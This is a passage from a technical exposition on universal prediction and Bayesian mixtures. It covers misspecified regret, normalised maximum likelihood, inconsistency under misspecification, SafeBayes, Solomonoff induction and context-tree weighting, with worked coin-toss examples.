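The wider range adds 0.077 at each end for toss 100 and 0.027 for toss 1,000. Allowing every possible coin as the truth raises the regret by only about 0.2%.

The misspecified regret can, however, grow faster than the capacity of the family. In an example by Feder and Polyanskiy, each observation is an endless list of noisy measurements. In the family, only the first measurement has an unknown mean and the others have mean zero. Under the true distribution, the later means can also be positive, up to a limit that halves from each measurement to the next. The capacity of the family grows like $\log n$ and the misspecified regret like $(\log n)^2$. However thin we make the shell around the family, it still contains distributions with infinitely many tiny unknown means, and more of these means become detectable as $n$ grows.

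Feder and Polyanskiy have a stronger result for bell curves with known variance and an unknown mean in a bounded range. Even if the measurements follow any other distribution, as long as they are independent and identically distributed, the best predictor's worst-case regret exceeds the family's capacity by an amount that tends to zero. Uniform weights on the mean do not quite achieve this. When measurements are nearly always zero but very rarely enormous, a single outlier can move the average outside the allowed range. In their example, this adds about 0.18 bits to the regret, however long the sequence. Their predictor reserves a little weight for a distribution that allows such averages.

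### Averaging only over the family

The optimal predictors in this theory average over all of $\Phi$, including sources outside the family. But a learner who knew how to average over $\Phi$ could have used it as the family, so Vituri and Feder also study a constrained version in which the learner may average only over the family. For a family of coins from 0.25 to 0.75 and a true coin anywhere from 0 to 1, they find numerically that the worst-case regret over the whole sequence is about 0.3 bits above the capacity of the family, for every length they tried. The best weights are the same as when the true coin is in the family.

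For smooth families, Jeffreys weights are provably asymptotically optimal if the closest member is in the interior of the family. The extra regret, compared with the case where the source is in the family, is at most $\frac12\log_2 e \approx 0.72$ bits per parameter and depends on how much the data fluctuate. For example, if a source alternates strictly between heads and tails, the closest coin is the fair one, and Laplace's rule ends up 4.66 bits behind it over 1,000 tosses. If the tosses really come from a fair coin, Laplace's rule ends up only 3.94 bits behind on average. The loss is smaller because a fair coin usually gives somewhat more or fewer than 500 heads, and Laplace's rule reduces its loss by adapting to the imbalance, whereas the alternating source always gives exactly 500.

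When the true distribution is outside the family, the mixture can also predict better than the closest member. Suppose the source picks a side at random and then repeats it forever. Over 1,000 flips, the fair coin is still the closest member and loses 1,000 bits, while Laplace's rule loses about 10.

The 0.3 bits depend on the right weights, and uniform weights do worse when the true distribution is outside the range. Suppose the learner spreads the weights uniformly from 0.25 to 0.75 and the coin never lands heads. After 1,000 tosses the learner is 9.4 bits behind the 0.25 coin, the closest member, whereas its expected regret is only 2.9 bits if the coin is fair. The regret grows like $\log_2 n$ instead of $\frac12\log_2 n$ because almost all the weight is on coins that fit noticeably worse than the 0.25 coin. As with the two-headed coin, the remedy is to put some extra weight at the ends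 of the range.

Plug-in predictors, which forecast with a single estimated member of the family, are more sensitive than mixtures to a true distribution outside it. Feder and Polyanskiy cite a result of Grünwald and de Rooij for families such as the Poisson distributions, which model counts and have a variance equal to their mean. If the true variance is $c$ times the variance under the closest member, the regret of the maximum-likelihood plug-in is about $\frac c2\log_2 n$. For counts with four times the Poisson variance, the leading term over 1,000 observations is about 20 bits, compared with about 5 for a mixture. Grünwald and Kotłowski later showed that no other estimate improves this rate.

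### Sequences that no source generated

At the extreme, $\Phi$ contains every distribution over sequences, including those that produce one fixed sequence with certainty. The closest member is then the source that gives that sequence the highest probability, so the learner competes with the best member in hindsight. In 1987 Yuri Shtarkov found the predictor with the smallest worst-case regret in this game. It is the *normalised maximum likelihood* predictor, or NML:

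$$Q_{\text{NML}}(z^n) = \frac{\max_\theta P_\theta(z^n)}{S_n}, \qquad S_n = \sum_{x^n}\max_\theta P_\theta(x^n).$$

NML has regret $\log_2 S_n$ on every sequence. *Worst-Case Bounds for the Logarithmic Loss of Predictors* (Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, 2001) explains that this is why it is optimal. The probabilities of any other predictor also add up to at most 1, so it must give at least one sequence a smaller probability than NML does, and its regret on that sequence is larger.

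For two tosses of a coin, the highest probabilities that any coin gives to the four sequences are 1, 1/4, 1/4 and 1. They add up to 2.5, so NML gives two heads a probability of 0.4 and has a regret of $\log_2 2.5 \approx 1.32$ bits on all four. For 1,000 tosses, the regrets against the best coin in hindsight compare as follows:

| Predictor | 500 heads (bits) | No heads (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| NML | 5.33 | 5.33 |
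| Add-½ rule (Jeffreys weights) | 5.31 | 5.81 |
| Laplace's rule (uniform weights) | 4.66 | 9.97 |

The worst case for Jeffreys weights is only half a bit above the optimum, and it stays that close for longer sequences.

NML's regret is higher than the capacity by about 0.72 bits per parameter. Feder and Polyanskiy argue that this difference comes from the comparison predictor, not from arbitrary data being harder to predict than random data. Even when a member of the family generates the data, letting the comparison predictor choose $\theta$ after seeing it raises the best achievable regret by the same 0.72 bits per parameter.

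NML is undefined when the sum $S_n$ over all possible sequences is infinite, as it is for bell curves whose mean can be any real number. The learner also has to know the length of the game in advance, because the forecasts depend on it. After one head, NML gives another head probability 0.800 if there are two tosses in total and 0.795 if there are three. The forecasts of a mixture with fixed weights don't depend on the length. *Alpha-NML Universal Predictors* (Bondaschi and Gastpar, 2022) defines a range of predictors between mixtures and NML, by averaging $P_\theta(z^n)^\alpha$ over the family, taking the root of order $\alpha$ and normalising. Setting $\alpha = 1$ gives the ordinary mixture, and the predictor approaches NML as $\alpha$ grows. In the two-toss game with Jeffreys weights, the forecast after one head is 0.75 for $\alpha = 1$ and 0.77 for $\alpha = 2$.

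For some families, every mixture has a worst-case regret many times that of NML. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi give the example of a fair coin and a coin with heads probability $\frac12 + \frac1{2n}$. These are so alike that NML's regret over 1,000 tosses is about 0.02 bits. The equal-weight mixture has a regret of 0.55 bits if no heads appear, and unequal weights make the worst case larger. The ratio of the two regrets grows like $\sqrt n$, but their difference is never more than about half a bit.

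Uniform weights do very well when the learner predicts each outcome in a fixed sequence of $N$ from all the others and the regret is averaged over the $N$ predictions. *Leave-One-Out Learning with Log-Loss* (Fogel and Feder, 2025) studies this setting. Suppose heads comes up $k$ times. With one head left out, Laplace's rule forecasts heads with probability $\frac{k}{N+1}$, against $\frac kN$ for the best coin, and tails works the same way. The average regret is exactly $\log_2\left(1+\frac1N\right)$ on every sequence. With $m$ possible outcomes it is about $\frac{m-1}{N}$ nats, and the paper proves that no predictor can improve on this leading term in the worst case.

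### Closest under log loss, wrong for the decision

The comparison with the closest member can also fail under other losses. The earlier bound on decisions used $\sqrt{D(P\|Q)/n}$, which does not tend to zero when $D(P\|Q)$ grows in proportion to $n$.

In the earlier example, the family contains the 0.2 and 0.8 coins, and the true coin is at 0.6. Someone offers a bet on each toss that pays $1 for heads and costs $3 for tails, so it is worth taking only if the chance of heads is above 3/4. The learner's forecast soon settles near 0.8, so the learner accepts nearly every bet, expecting to gain about 20 cents each time but losing 60 cents on average. Over 1,000 tosses the learner loses about $600, while someone who believed in the 0.2 coin would have refused every bet and lost nothing. The 0.8 coin is closer to the true coin overall, but it puts the chance of heads above 3/4 when the true chance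 is below 3/4.

Two studies have shown that the average can go wrong even when the member closest to the true distribution is also the best one for the decision, so a badly chosen family may not be to blame.

### Infinitely many bad classifiers

In *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification*, Grünwald and Langford construct a case where a learner predicts a label, 0 or 1, from a list of features. There is one classifier per feature, and it outputs that feature's value. One classifier is wrong 20% of the time, and the infinitely many others are wrong 35% of the time. To apply Bayes' rule, the learner turns each classifier into a source by assuming that it errs with the same probability on every example, and puts uniform weights on the possible values of that probability. The weight on the $k$th classifier falls roughly like $1/k$.

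The assumption is false because the bad classifiers make all their mistakes on "hard" examples, which are 70% of the total. Each bad classifier is right on only half of the hard examples, independently of the others, and is always right on the rest. After 10,000 examples, about 7,000 of them hard, a given bad classifier has made no mistakes with probability about $2^{-7000}$. But the list contains infinitely many bad classifiers, so we can expect to find one with no mistakes among roughly the first $2^{7000}$. Its initial weight is about $2^{-7000}$, which is equivalent to 7,000 bits of log loss. The good classifier has made about 2,000 mistakes, and its log loss is about 7,220 bits. The bad classifier with no mistakes therefore has far more posterior weight than the good one, but it will still be wrong on 35% of new examples.

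More data does not help, because a larger sample has its own lucky classifiers further down the list. Grünwald and Langford prove that the error rate stays too high for all large samples, with probability approaching 1. This holds for the single classifier with the most posterior weight and, after a small change to the hard examples, for the weighted average. When the best classifier errs 20% of the time, the learner's error rate can be as high as 36%. This remains true even if the best classifier starts with 99% of the weight.

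The log-loss guarantee holds throughout, but it only weakly limits the number of mistakes. Each mistake adds at least one bit to the learner's log loss, which is at most about 0.72 bits per example in the long run. The guarantee therefore ensures only that the learner is wrong no more than about 72% of the time, whereas random guessing is wrong 50% of the time.

The construction needs an infinite list. If the list is finite, or simple enough that observed error rates approach the true ones for all classifiers at once, the weights settle on the closest member, which here is also the best classifier. Adding every average of the sources to the family also makes the weights converge, but the closest average may classify worse than the best single classifier. Grünwald and Langford recommend scoring each classifier by its observed error rate plus

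$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac1w+\ln m}{2m}},$$

where $m$ is the number of examples and $w$ the classifier's initial weight, and choosing the lowest score. In the example the lucky classifier scores about 0.49. The good one scores about 0.22 if it starts with half the weight, so the learner picks it. With enough data this rule comes as close as we like to the best error rate on the list, whatever the true source is.

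### Easy data that make regression worse

The classification example is artificial, so Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, look for the same effect in ordinary regression. The learner fits a curve to points $(x, y)$ using polynomials of degree up to 50, and assumes that the noise has the same size at every $x$. The true curve is zero everywhere. Half the points have a random $x$ between $-1$ and $1$ and a $y$ that is pure noise around zero. The other half are exactly at $(0,0)$.

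The best prediction is $y = 0$ everywhere, and the family contains it. With 100 points, however, the average over the posterior weights is a wavy curve that predicts badly. The same method works very well if the learner deletes the points at $(0,0)$, even though they lie exactly on the line $y = 0$ and should be harmless. In the main experiments, which use many independent inputs instead of powers of $x$, the weights move to more and more complex models as the sample grows.

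The reason is that the mixture is too good at log loss. Every member of the family has the same noise level everywhere, so the closest one has a level between those of the noisy points and the exact ones. An average of many wavy curves that all pass near $(0,0)$ gives forecasts that are narrow at $x=0$, where the curves agree, and wide elsewhere, where they differ. This fits the data better than any single member does, an effect Grünwald and van Ommen call *hypercompression*. The complex curves gain weight by fitting the noise pattern, and the squared error gets worse.

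### A slower learning rate

Grünwald and van Ommen's remedy is to let the weights respond less strongly to the data. They use

$$w_\eta(\theta \mid z^n) \propto w(\theta)\,P_\theta(z^n)^\eta,$$

where $\eta$ is the *learning rate*. Bayes' rule has $\eta = 1$, and with $\eta = 0$ the weights never change. With $\eta = 0.4$, a source has to lose 2.5 extra bits, instead of one, before its relative weight halves.

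The learner has to find a suitable $\eta$ from the data. Choosing the $\eta$ that minimises the log loss of the mixture's forecasts does not work, because the mixture already has low log loss at $\eta = 1$, so this usually gives a value near 1. The SafeBayes method instead scores each $\eta$ by the expected log loss of forecasting each round with a single source, drawn at random according to the current weights. With equal weights on the 0.2 and 0.8 coins, the averaged forecast of 1/2 loses 1 bit on the next toss, but a randomly drawn coin loses 1.32 bits on average. The difference disappears when nearly all the weight is on one coin. The score therefore penalises an $\eta$ that leaves the weights spread over sources with conflicting forecasts, as happens in hypercompression.

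In the polynomial example SafeBayes chooses $\eta \approx 0.4$, and its predictions are close to the best possible. Across the experiments it does much better than ordinary averaging when the noise varies, and hardly worse when the family is correct. Several standard methods for choosing a model, including cross-validation, also do badly on these data. The evidence comes from simulations, not a proof, and the authors say more study is needed to learn whether real data cause similar failures. They consider ordinary averaging good enough for a learner who cares only about log loss.

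## How large can the family be made?

A larger family is less likely to leave out the true source. At the extreme, the family contains, for each sequence of $n$ zeros and ones, a source that produces it with certainty. This family covers every possible outcome of $n$ rounds, and uniform weights favour no sequence over another.

The resulting predictor never learns. Each sequence has probability $2^{-n}$ under the mixture, and after any beginning, half of the sequences that are still possible continue with a 1, so the forecast is 1/2 in every round, even after 999 zeros in a row. The list has $M = 2^n$ members, so the bound for lists allows the learner to lose up to $\log_2 M = n$ bits to the source that produced the data, and the learner loses exactly that many.

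Neither better weights nor any other method can help. Ryabko gives a short proof. For any predictor, there is a sequence in which each outcome is the one to which the predictor gave the smaller probability. The predictor loses at least 1 bit in every round on that sequence.

### What the family treats as alike

Uniform weights on the bias of a coin also look like a refusal to take sides, yet they do learn. After ten heads in a row, Laplace's rule gives another head a probability of 11/12. The difference lies in what gets the equal shares, which for the coins, as we saw, is each possible *number* of heads and not each sequence. For four tosses, the two methods compare as follows:

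| Sequence | Equal weights on the 16 sequences | Equal weights on all biases |
|---|---|---|
| Four heads | 0.0625 | 0.200 |
| Three heads, then tails | 0.0625 | 0.050 |
| Two heads, then two tails | 0.0625 | 0.033 |

After three heads, the first method makes another head as likely as a tail, and the second makes it four times as likely.

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap faced the same choice around 1950, when he was looking for a logical measure of how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. One candidate gave equal weight to every complete description of the world. The other grouped descriptions that differ only in which individual has which property, gave the groups equal weight, and divided each group's weight equally among its members. Carnap rejected the first because it makes learning from experience impossible. With two possible outcomes, the second gives Laplace's rule. Hutter (2007),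 in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, notes that the more general rule of adding a constant to each count matches the confirmation function in Carnap's later work.

Learning is possible for a coin because it has only one unknown, whereas the family of all sequences adds a new unknown in every round, as does Hutter's earlier family with a separate choice in each round. How the learner categorises the outcomes matters much less. For example, Hutter considers someone who records balls as black, white or coloured, instead of black or not black, and puts uniform weights on the three probabilities. After ten black balls, this person gives another black ball a probability of 11/13 instead of 11/12.

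### Families between the coin and everything

Many useful families are much larger than the family of coins but smaller than the set of all sequences. One contains every Markov chain with two outcomes, whatever the length of its memory. A larger one contains every *stationary* source, meaning a source for which the probability of a pattern does not depend on when it occurs. A learner can predict each member of these families, but with weaker guarantees than for coins.

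Suppose a source repeats a string of $n$ outcomes forever, starting at a random point in the cycle. This source is stationary and has a memory of at most $n$. Strings that are rotations of one another give the same source, so there are at least $2^n/n$ different sources, and the first $n$ outcomes identify the source. By the earlier argument about sources that are easy to tell apart, every predictor has a redundancy of at least $n - \log_2 n$ bits on at least one of them. For 1,000 rounds this is 990 bits, almost as much as for the family of all sequences.

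But the worst source changes with $n$. Any one of these sources becomes predictable once its cycle has repeated enough times, so a predictor's regret per round can still tend to zero on every source.

| Family (two outcomes) | Worst-case redundancy over $n$ rounds (bits) | Regret per round on one fixed source |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | About $\frac12\log_2 n$ | Tends to zero, with one rate for all |
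| All finite memories | At least $n-\log_2 n$ | Tends to zero like $\frac{\log n}{n}$, with a constant that depends on the source |
| All stationary sources | At least $n-\log_2 n$ | Tends to zero, but possibly very slowly |
| All sources | $n$ | Stays at 1 bit or more for some source |

A stationary source may have a memory that never ends, so no Markov chain matches it exactly. Let $h_k$ be the expected loss per round of a forecaster who knows the source but sees only the last $k$ outcomes. As $k$ grows, $h_k$ falls to a limit $h$, the loss of someone who sees the whole past. Now average over all memory lengths, with weight $\pi_k$ on length $k$ and Laplace's rule in each context. For every $k$, the regret per round is at most

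$$(h_k - h) + \frac{2^k\log_2(n+1) + k + \log_2\frac{1}{\pi_k}}{n}.$$

For any fixed $k$, the fraction vanishes as $n$ grows, leaving $h_k - h$, which we can make as small as we like by choosing a larger $k$. The regret per round therefore tends to zero, at a rate that depends on how quickly $h_k$ falls to $h$ and can be arbitrarily slow. Boris Ryabko (not the Daniil Ryabko of the proof above) constructed the first mixture of this kind for all stationary sources in 1988.

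For some families the best possible regret per round lies strictly between 0 and 1 bit. Suppose someone may swap the coin for another at unknown moments, up to once in a hundred tosses. Ryabko gives a formula that puts the unavoidable regret at about 0.043 bits per toss, but it counts only the regret from learning each new bias and leaves out the regret from not knowing when the swaps happen. If the coins are two-headed and two-tailed, and a swap happens with probability 1/100 on each toss, the sequence has an entropy of 0.081 bits per toss, so no predictor can guarantee a lower regret than that. A mixture over the swap times and the biases has a regret of at most about 0.124 bits per toss.

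### Averaging over families

A learner who allows for a long memory by using only the family with the longest memory loses more than necessary if the source turns out to be simple. With a memory of ten outcomes and uniform weights in each of the 1,024 contexts, the learner loses about 4,000 bits over a million tosses of a fair coin, compared with about 9 for Laplace's rule without memory.

The remedy is a mixture in two stages. The learner first averages the sources within each family $i$, and then averages the resulting mixtures with weights $\pi_i$. By the same inequality as for lists, the redundancy on a source in family $i$ is at most that of the family's own mixture plus $\log_2\frac{1}{\pi_i}$. If each family's mixture is close to the best one, this comes to about

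$$C_i(n) + \log_2\frac{1}{\pi_i} \text{ bits},$$

where $C_i(n)$ is the capacity of family $i$. If the memoryless family has weight 1/2, allowing for longer memories adds only one bit on the fair coin, for a total of about 10. The rest of the weight is available for the longer memories. With weights $\frac{1}{(k+1)(k+2)}$, a memory of ten costs 7 extra bits, which hardly matters to a learner who must estimate 1,024 probabilities anyway. Feder and Merhav draw the general lesson that richer families should get smaller weights, chosen so that the second term is a small fraction of the first.

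Giving each family equal weight is different from giving each source equal weight. Suppose one family has two sources and another has a million. If all 1,000,002 sources have equal weight, the bound is 19.9 bits for each. If each family instead has weight 1/2, split equally among its sources, the bound is 2 bits for sources in the small family and 20.9 bits for those in the large one. Weighting by family therefore raises the bound by one bit for the large family and lowers it by almost 18 bits for the small one.

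Feder and Merhav also show that hardly anything can beat this construction. For most sources in most families, as measured by the learner's own weights, no other predictor has a much smaller redundancy. If the data reveal which family the source belongs to, as they do for Markov chains of different memory lengths, the sum above is essentially the least that any predictor can achieve. (Context-tree weighting is an efficient version of the same idea for memories whose length varies with the context.)

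### Every source that a computer can calculate

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of algorithmic information theory, proposed what looks like the largest reasonable family. It contains every source whose probabilities a computer program can calculate. As noted earlier, these sources form a countable list, so they can all have positive weights. Hutter uses the weights

$$w(P) = 2^{-K(P)},$$

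where $K(P)$, the *Kolmogorov complexity* of the source, is the length in bits of the shortest program that calculates it. The programs obey the rule for codewords that none is the beginning of another, which keeps the sum of the weights below 1. The redundancy on any computable source is then at most $K(P)$ bits, however long the game lasts. If a 500-bit program can calculate the true probabilities, the learner loses at most 500 bits by not knowing which program it is.

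No other computable choice of weights improves much on this bound. Given a program for weights $w'$, a computer can assign shorter names to sources with larger weights, so that naming a source $P$ takes about $\log_2\frac{1}{w'(P)}$ bits. Hence $K(P)$ exceeds $\log_2\frac{1}{w'(P)}$ by at most the length of that program, plus a constant.

Solomonoff's mixture can also work when the true source is not computable, as with a coin whose bias no program can calculate. The uniform mixture of all coins, which predicts by Laplace's rule, is computable, so it is one of the distributions in Solomonoff's mixture. The total log loss of Solomonoff's mixture therefore exceeds that of Laplace's rule by at most the length in bits of a program for that rule.

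Solomonoff's mixture can also be described in terms of uniform weights. Hutter points out that the probability it gives to $z^n$ is, up to a constant factor, the probability that a universal computer's output starts with $z^n$ when its program is made of fair coin tosses. All programs of a given length are then equally likely, whereas in the family that never learns, all *outputs* of a given length are equally likely. If a 100-bit program prints zeros forever, a million zeros have a probability of at least $2^{-100}$, instead of $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$. Regular sequences get larger shares of the probability because many long programs begin with a short one that prints them.

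The weights have an odd side effect. After a long run of sunrises, the mixture assigns a probability of about $2^{-K(n)}$ to the sun failing to rise on day $n$. This probability is larger when $n$ has a short description, so it is higher on day $2^{20}$ than on an ordinary day nearby.

### Why no computer can run it

In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam made an argument against Carnap that, as Sterkenburg explains, also applies to Solomonoff's mixture. It shows that no computer program can make forecasts that become accurate on every computable sequence. Given any forecasting program, we can build a sequence by always choosing an outcome to which the program gives a probability of at most 1/2. This sequence is computable, because we can calculate it by running the program, but the program loses at least 1 bit per round on it. The same construction showed that every predictor fails on the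 family of all sequences, and the only new observation here is that the sequence is computable if the predictor is.

Leonid Levin eased part of the difficulty by adding incomplete sources, whose programs may stop producing output. A computer can approximate the resulting mixture's probabilities from below, with estimates that never decrease. But a forecast is a ratio of two such probabilities, and its approximations can move in either direction. The learner never knows how close the current estimate is. Sterkenburg adds that getting a forecast requires stopping the calculation at some point, and if a program decides when to stop, the resulting predictor is computable and loses the guarantee.

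A learner can instead use a smaller list that a computer can go through. Leshem (2026), in *Universal Individual-Sequence Prediction with a Primitive-Recursive Superpredictor*, uses the primitive-recursive forecasters, programs in which the number of repetitions of each loop is set before the loop starts, so they always finish. The construction adds the forecasters one at a time, gives number $e$ an initial weight of $\frac{1}{(e+1)(e+2)}$, and then adjusts the weights by past performance. Its loss is the expected number of wrong guesses, and its regret per round against every forecaster on the list tends to zero on every sequence. By an argument like Putnam's, the combined predictor cannot be primitive recursive. On one computable sequence, no forecaster on the list does better than chance in the long run, but combining them in a suitable order gives a loss per round that tends to zero.

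### How large the constant can be

The length of a program depends on the computer that runs it. Any universal computer can simulate any other with a translation program, so changing the computer changes $K(P)$ by at most a constant that does not depend on $P$. That constant can be arbitrarily large, depending on the computers. For example, a computer could print only zeros unless the program starts with a particular billion-bit password. This computer is still universal, but with it almost every source has a bound of more than a billion bits.

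Choosing a computer thus amounts to choosing weights. Sterkenburg reports a theorem that the mixtures that come from universal computers are exactly those with computable positive weights on Levin's enlarged list. Any of them has the long-run guarantee, so the guarantee comes from covering every source and does not show that short programs deserve more weight. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) cites examples by Jan Leike and Hutter in which any rule for acting, in any environment, is optimal for some choice of computer.

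Even on a sensible computer, the constant can be large. In one of Hutter's examples, each observation is an image that takes about a million bits to describe, and every image is the same. The general bound allows a total of about a million errors, but the learner needs to see only a few copies, because the first image contains nearly all the information about the source. Hutter therefore also bounds the errors still to come by the length of the shortest program for the source *given the data so far*, plus a term for the number of observations. However, Hutter concedes that the forecasts can be arbitrary for sequences shorter than a typical translation program, and suggests lengthening the sequence by putting existing scientific knowledge in front of the data.

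### Is it enough for the weights to reach the truth?

Frey and colleagues require little more than that the weights cover the true source. One way to make this precise is to require that the source lie in the *support* of $w$, meaning that every neighbourhood of it has positive weight. If the family is a list and the true source has positive weight, the $\log_2\frac1w$ bound is enough to show that the mixture is universal.

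In a smooth family with finitely many parameters, it is also enough for the true parameter to lie in the support of the weights. The earlier argument about regions bounds the regret per round by $\frac1n\log_2\frac{1}{w(B)}$ plus the largest one-round divergence within the region $B$. The first term vanishes as $n$ grows, and choosing a smaller region reduces the second. This is why a mixture of coins with fractional biases can predict tosses of a coin with heads probability $1/\sqrt2 \approx 0.7071$. The 0.7 coin is 30th on the list by denominator, has a weight of 1/930, and loses only 0.00018 bits per toss relative to the true coin. Over 1,000 tosses, the mixture's redundancy is therefore at most 10.1 bits.

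The argument requires neighbours that stay close to the truth in every round. In larger families, a source can be close to the truth for a long time and then differ from it completely. Ryabko gives an example in which source $k$ produces $k$ zeros and then only ones, for $k = 1, 2, 3, \dots$, and the true source produces only zeros. The true source is not on the list, but for any $n$ all the sources from $k = n$ onwards agree with it on the first $n$ outcomes, so it is in the support of any prior that gives every listed source positive weight.

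With weights proportional to $1/k^2$, the sources that agree with the truth for 1,000 rounds have a total weight of about 1/1,645, and the learner loses 10.7 bits. With weights $2^{-k}$, their total weight is $2^{-999}$, and the learner loses 999 bits. Under these weights, the source that is about to switch to ones always has as much weight as all the later ones together, so the forecast stays at 1/2 forever. Although every source has positive weight, the learner does no better on this sequence than it would with uniform weights on all sequences. Its average loss per round goes to zero only if the total weight of the sources that still agree with the truth shrinks more slowly than exponentially.

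Support also doesn't guarantee good predictions about the distant future. Under uniform weights on all biases, "all ravens are black" corresponds to the single point $\theta = 1$, which has zero weight however many black ravens are seen. After 1,000 black ravens, Laplace's rule gives the next one a 99.9% chance of being black, but gives only a 0.1% chance that the next million will all be black. Hutter puts half the weight on $\theta = 1$, which raises the chance for the next million to 99.9% as well and adds at most one bit to the loss on any other coin.

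### Mixtures for any family at all

Some families are neither lists nor smooth, and uniform weights on them may not even have a meaning. Ryabko proves that mixtures are still sufficient. Take any family and any predictor as a rival. Some mixture of countably many members of the family has a redundancy at most

$$8\log_2 n + O(\log\log n)$$

bits larger than the rival's, for every source in the family and every $n$. Merhav and Feder's earlier result, that some mixture is at least as good as any rival, allows a different mixture for each $n$. Here a single mixture serves for games of every length, so the best possible worst-case regret per round in the long run is always within reach of a mixture, even if it isn't zero.

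For some families, the extra term cannot be reduced to a constant. Ryabko's example uses the sequences that contain only zeros from some point on, which appeared in the discussion of endless lists, and compares mixtures of them with a fair coin. Any such mixture falls behind the fair coin on some of these sequences, by a number of bits that grows with $n$, though possibly very slowly.

The theorem applies even when the family contains every sequence in which the share of ones tends to 1/3, each as a source that produces it with certainty. A forecaster who always gives a one probability 1/3 loses 0.918 bits per round, and no predictor can do better on all of them. A mixture of countably many of these sequences does equally well, although each component gives every outcome probability 0 or 1. For each length $n$, the mixture needs only one sequence for each typical beginning of that length,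 or about $2^{0.918n}$ sequences. The proof shows that suitable members and weights exist, but gives no practical way to find them.

All this assumes that the family contains the true source. If it does not, and the learner is judged against the best member, every mixture can fail. Ryabko constructs a family over the outcomes 0, 1 and 2. Each member has its own sequence of zeros and ones in which the share of ones tends to 1/3. As long as the data follow that sequence, the member assigns probability 1/3 to a one and 2/3 to a zero. After the first mismatch, it predicts 2 forever.

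When the data are one of the private sequences, the member with that sequence loses 0.918 bits per round, and so does a learner who ignores the family and always gives a one probability 1/3. A mixture does worse because each outcome contradicts some of the members, which then give a 2 probability 1 in the next round. These members lose their weight only when the next outcome is not a 2, and that outcome contradicts other members. For any choice of weights, there are sequences on which the mixture loses about 1.84 bits per round, more than the 1.58 bits lost by giving each of the three outcomes probability 1/3.

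This cannot happen with a countable family, where the fixed bound for lists applies. Ryabko concludes that it is better to choose a family large enough to contain the true source, even if the best possible regret per round is then positive. The example is contrived, though, and for some large families a predictor can match the best member. Ryabko (2010) proves in *On the Relation between Realizable and Nonrealizable Cases of the Sequence Prediction Problem* that one predictor can do as well in the long run as the best finite-memory source, whatever generates the data. No predictor can do this for the family of all stationary sources, although Boris Ryabko's mixture predicts any stationary source that generates the data.

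## How is the mixture computed, and can a neural network learn it?

A learner can use a mixture only if it can calculate the forecasts. No computer can do this for Solomonoff's mixture, and Leshem notes that the running times of primitive-recursive programs, the computable substitute, can be astronomically large. Ordinary parametric families pose a milder version of the problem. With a list of sources, the learner updates one weight per source after each outcome, which is easy unless the list is enormous. With a continuous parameter, the forecast is a ratio of two integrals:

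$$Q(z_t \mid z^{t-1}) = \frac{\int w(\theta)P_\theta(z^t)\,d\theta}{\int w(\theta)P_\theta(z^{t-1})\,d\theta}.$$

Kontoyiannis, Mertzanis and colleagues (2020) say in *Bayesian context trees* that the most basic difficulty of Bayesian methods is the denominator of Bayes' rule, an integral over the parameters that usually has no known formula. With one parameter, a computer can approximate the integral with a sum over a fine grid. With eight parameters and 100 grid points for each, the sum has $10^{16}$ terms. At a billion terms per second, one forecast would take about four months.

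### Weights that turn the integral into counting

For some weights the integral has a simple answer. Take a coin and weights proportional to $[\theta(1-\theta)]^{\beta-1}$. After $k$ heads in $n$ tosses, Bayes' rule multiplies them by $\theta^k(1-\theta)^{n-k}$, so the posterior weights are proportional to

$$\theta^{\,k+\beta-1}(1-\theta)^{\,n-k+\beta-1}.$$

This is the same kind of curve with different exponents, so statisticians call the weights *conjugate* to the family. The learner stores the two exponents and adds 1 to one of them after each toss. The forecast of heads is the average of $\theta$ under this curve, which gives the earlier rule of adding $\beta$ to each count. Laplace's rule and the add-½ rule can both be computed by hand. For $S$ possible outcomes, the corresponding weights are *symmetric Dirichlet*, proportional to the product of the outcome probabilities, each raised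 to the power $\beta-1$. Bondaschi and Gastpar write the resulting forecast for an outcome seen $k$ times as $\frac{k+\beta}{n+S\beta}$.

The probability of a sequence under a Markov chain is a product with one factor for each context, and each factor depends only on that context's probabilities. If the weights for different contexts are independent, the integral splits into a product of integrals, one for each context, so the learner applies the add-$\beta$ rule separately in each context. For two outcomes and a memory of three rounds, it needs 16 counters, and each forecast takes one division.

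The shortcut depends on both conditions. Suppose a meteorologist is sure that rain is more likely after a wet day than after a dry one, and sets the weights of all other chains to zero. What happens after dry days is then evidence about what happens after wet ones, so the two contexts are no longer independent. The forecast still exists, but it isn't a simple ratio of counts.

### Averaging over every tree of contexts

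Counting takes little computation even with long memories. For Shannon's 27 symbols and a memory of three, the learner needs about half a million counters. The problem with long memories is redundancy, because most contexts occur too rarely for the learner to estimate the probabilities of the next symbol.

Often only part of the past matters. After a wet day the chance of rain might be the same whatever came earlier, while after a dry day it might also depend on the day before. Such a source has three contexts (wet, dry after wet, dry after dry), whereas a full two-day memory has four. We can draw the contexts as a tree that branches further into the past only where earlier symbols change the probabilities. In an example from Kontoyiannis and colleagues with three symbols and a memory of up to five, a tree with 13 contexts needs 26 parameters, while a full memory of five symbols needs 486.

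The learner does not know the right tree. With two outcomes there are 5 trees for a memory of up to two rounds, 26 for three, 677 for four, and more than $10^{181}$ for ten. Earlier methods used the data to estimate the relevant context and then forecast from it. They needed tuning constants that had little effect in the long run but a large one on sequences of realistic length. Willems, Shtarkov and Tjalkens (1995), in *The Context-Tree Weighting Method*, avoided estimating the context by averaging over all the trees and all their parameters.

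Their method works because, for any given tree, the probability of the data is a product over contexts. Different trees share most of their factors, so the huge sum can be rearranged into a short calculation. For each context $s$, let $P_e^s$ be the probability that the add-½ rule gives to the outcomes that followed $s$. Either the tree stops at $s$, and everything that follows $s$ counts as tosses of a single coin, or it splits $s$ into the two longer contexts $0s$ and $1s$, which look one round further back. The method gives each option a weight of one half:

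$$P_w^s = \tfrac12 P_e^s + \tfrac12 P_w^{0s}P_w^{1s}.$$

Contexts at the maximum depth cannot be split further, so $P_w^s = P_e^s$ there. The value of $P_w^s$ at the root, where the context is empty, is the probability that the whole mixture assigns to the data.

Take the sequence that Willems and colleagues use, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, preceded by 0, 1, 0, and allow a memory of at most two rounds. We start with the longest contexts and work towards the root:

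| Context (oldest first) | Zeros and ones that followed | $P_e$ | $P_w$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 and 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1, 0 | 2 and 1 | 1/16 | 1/16 |
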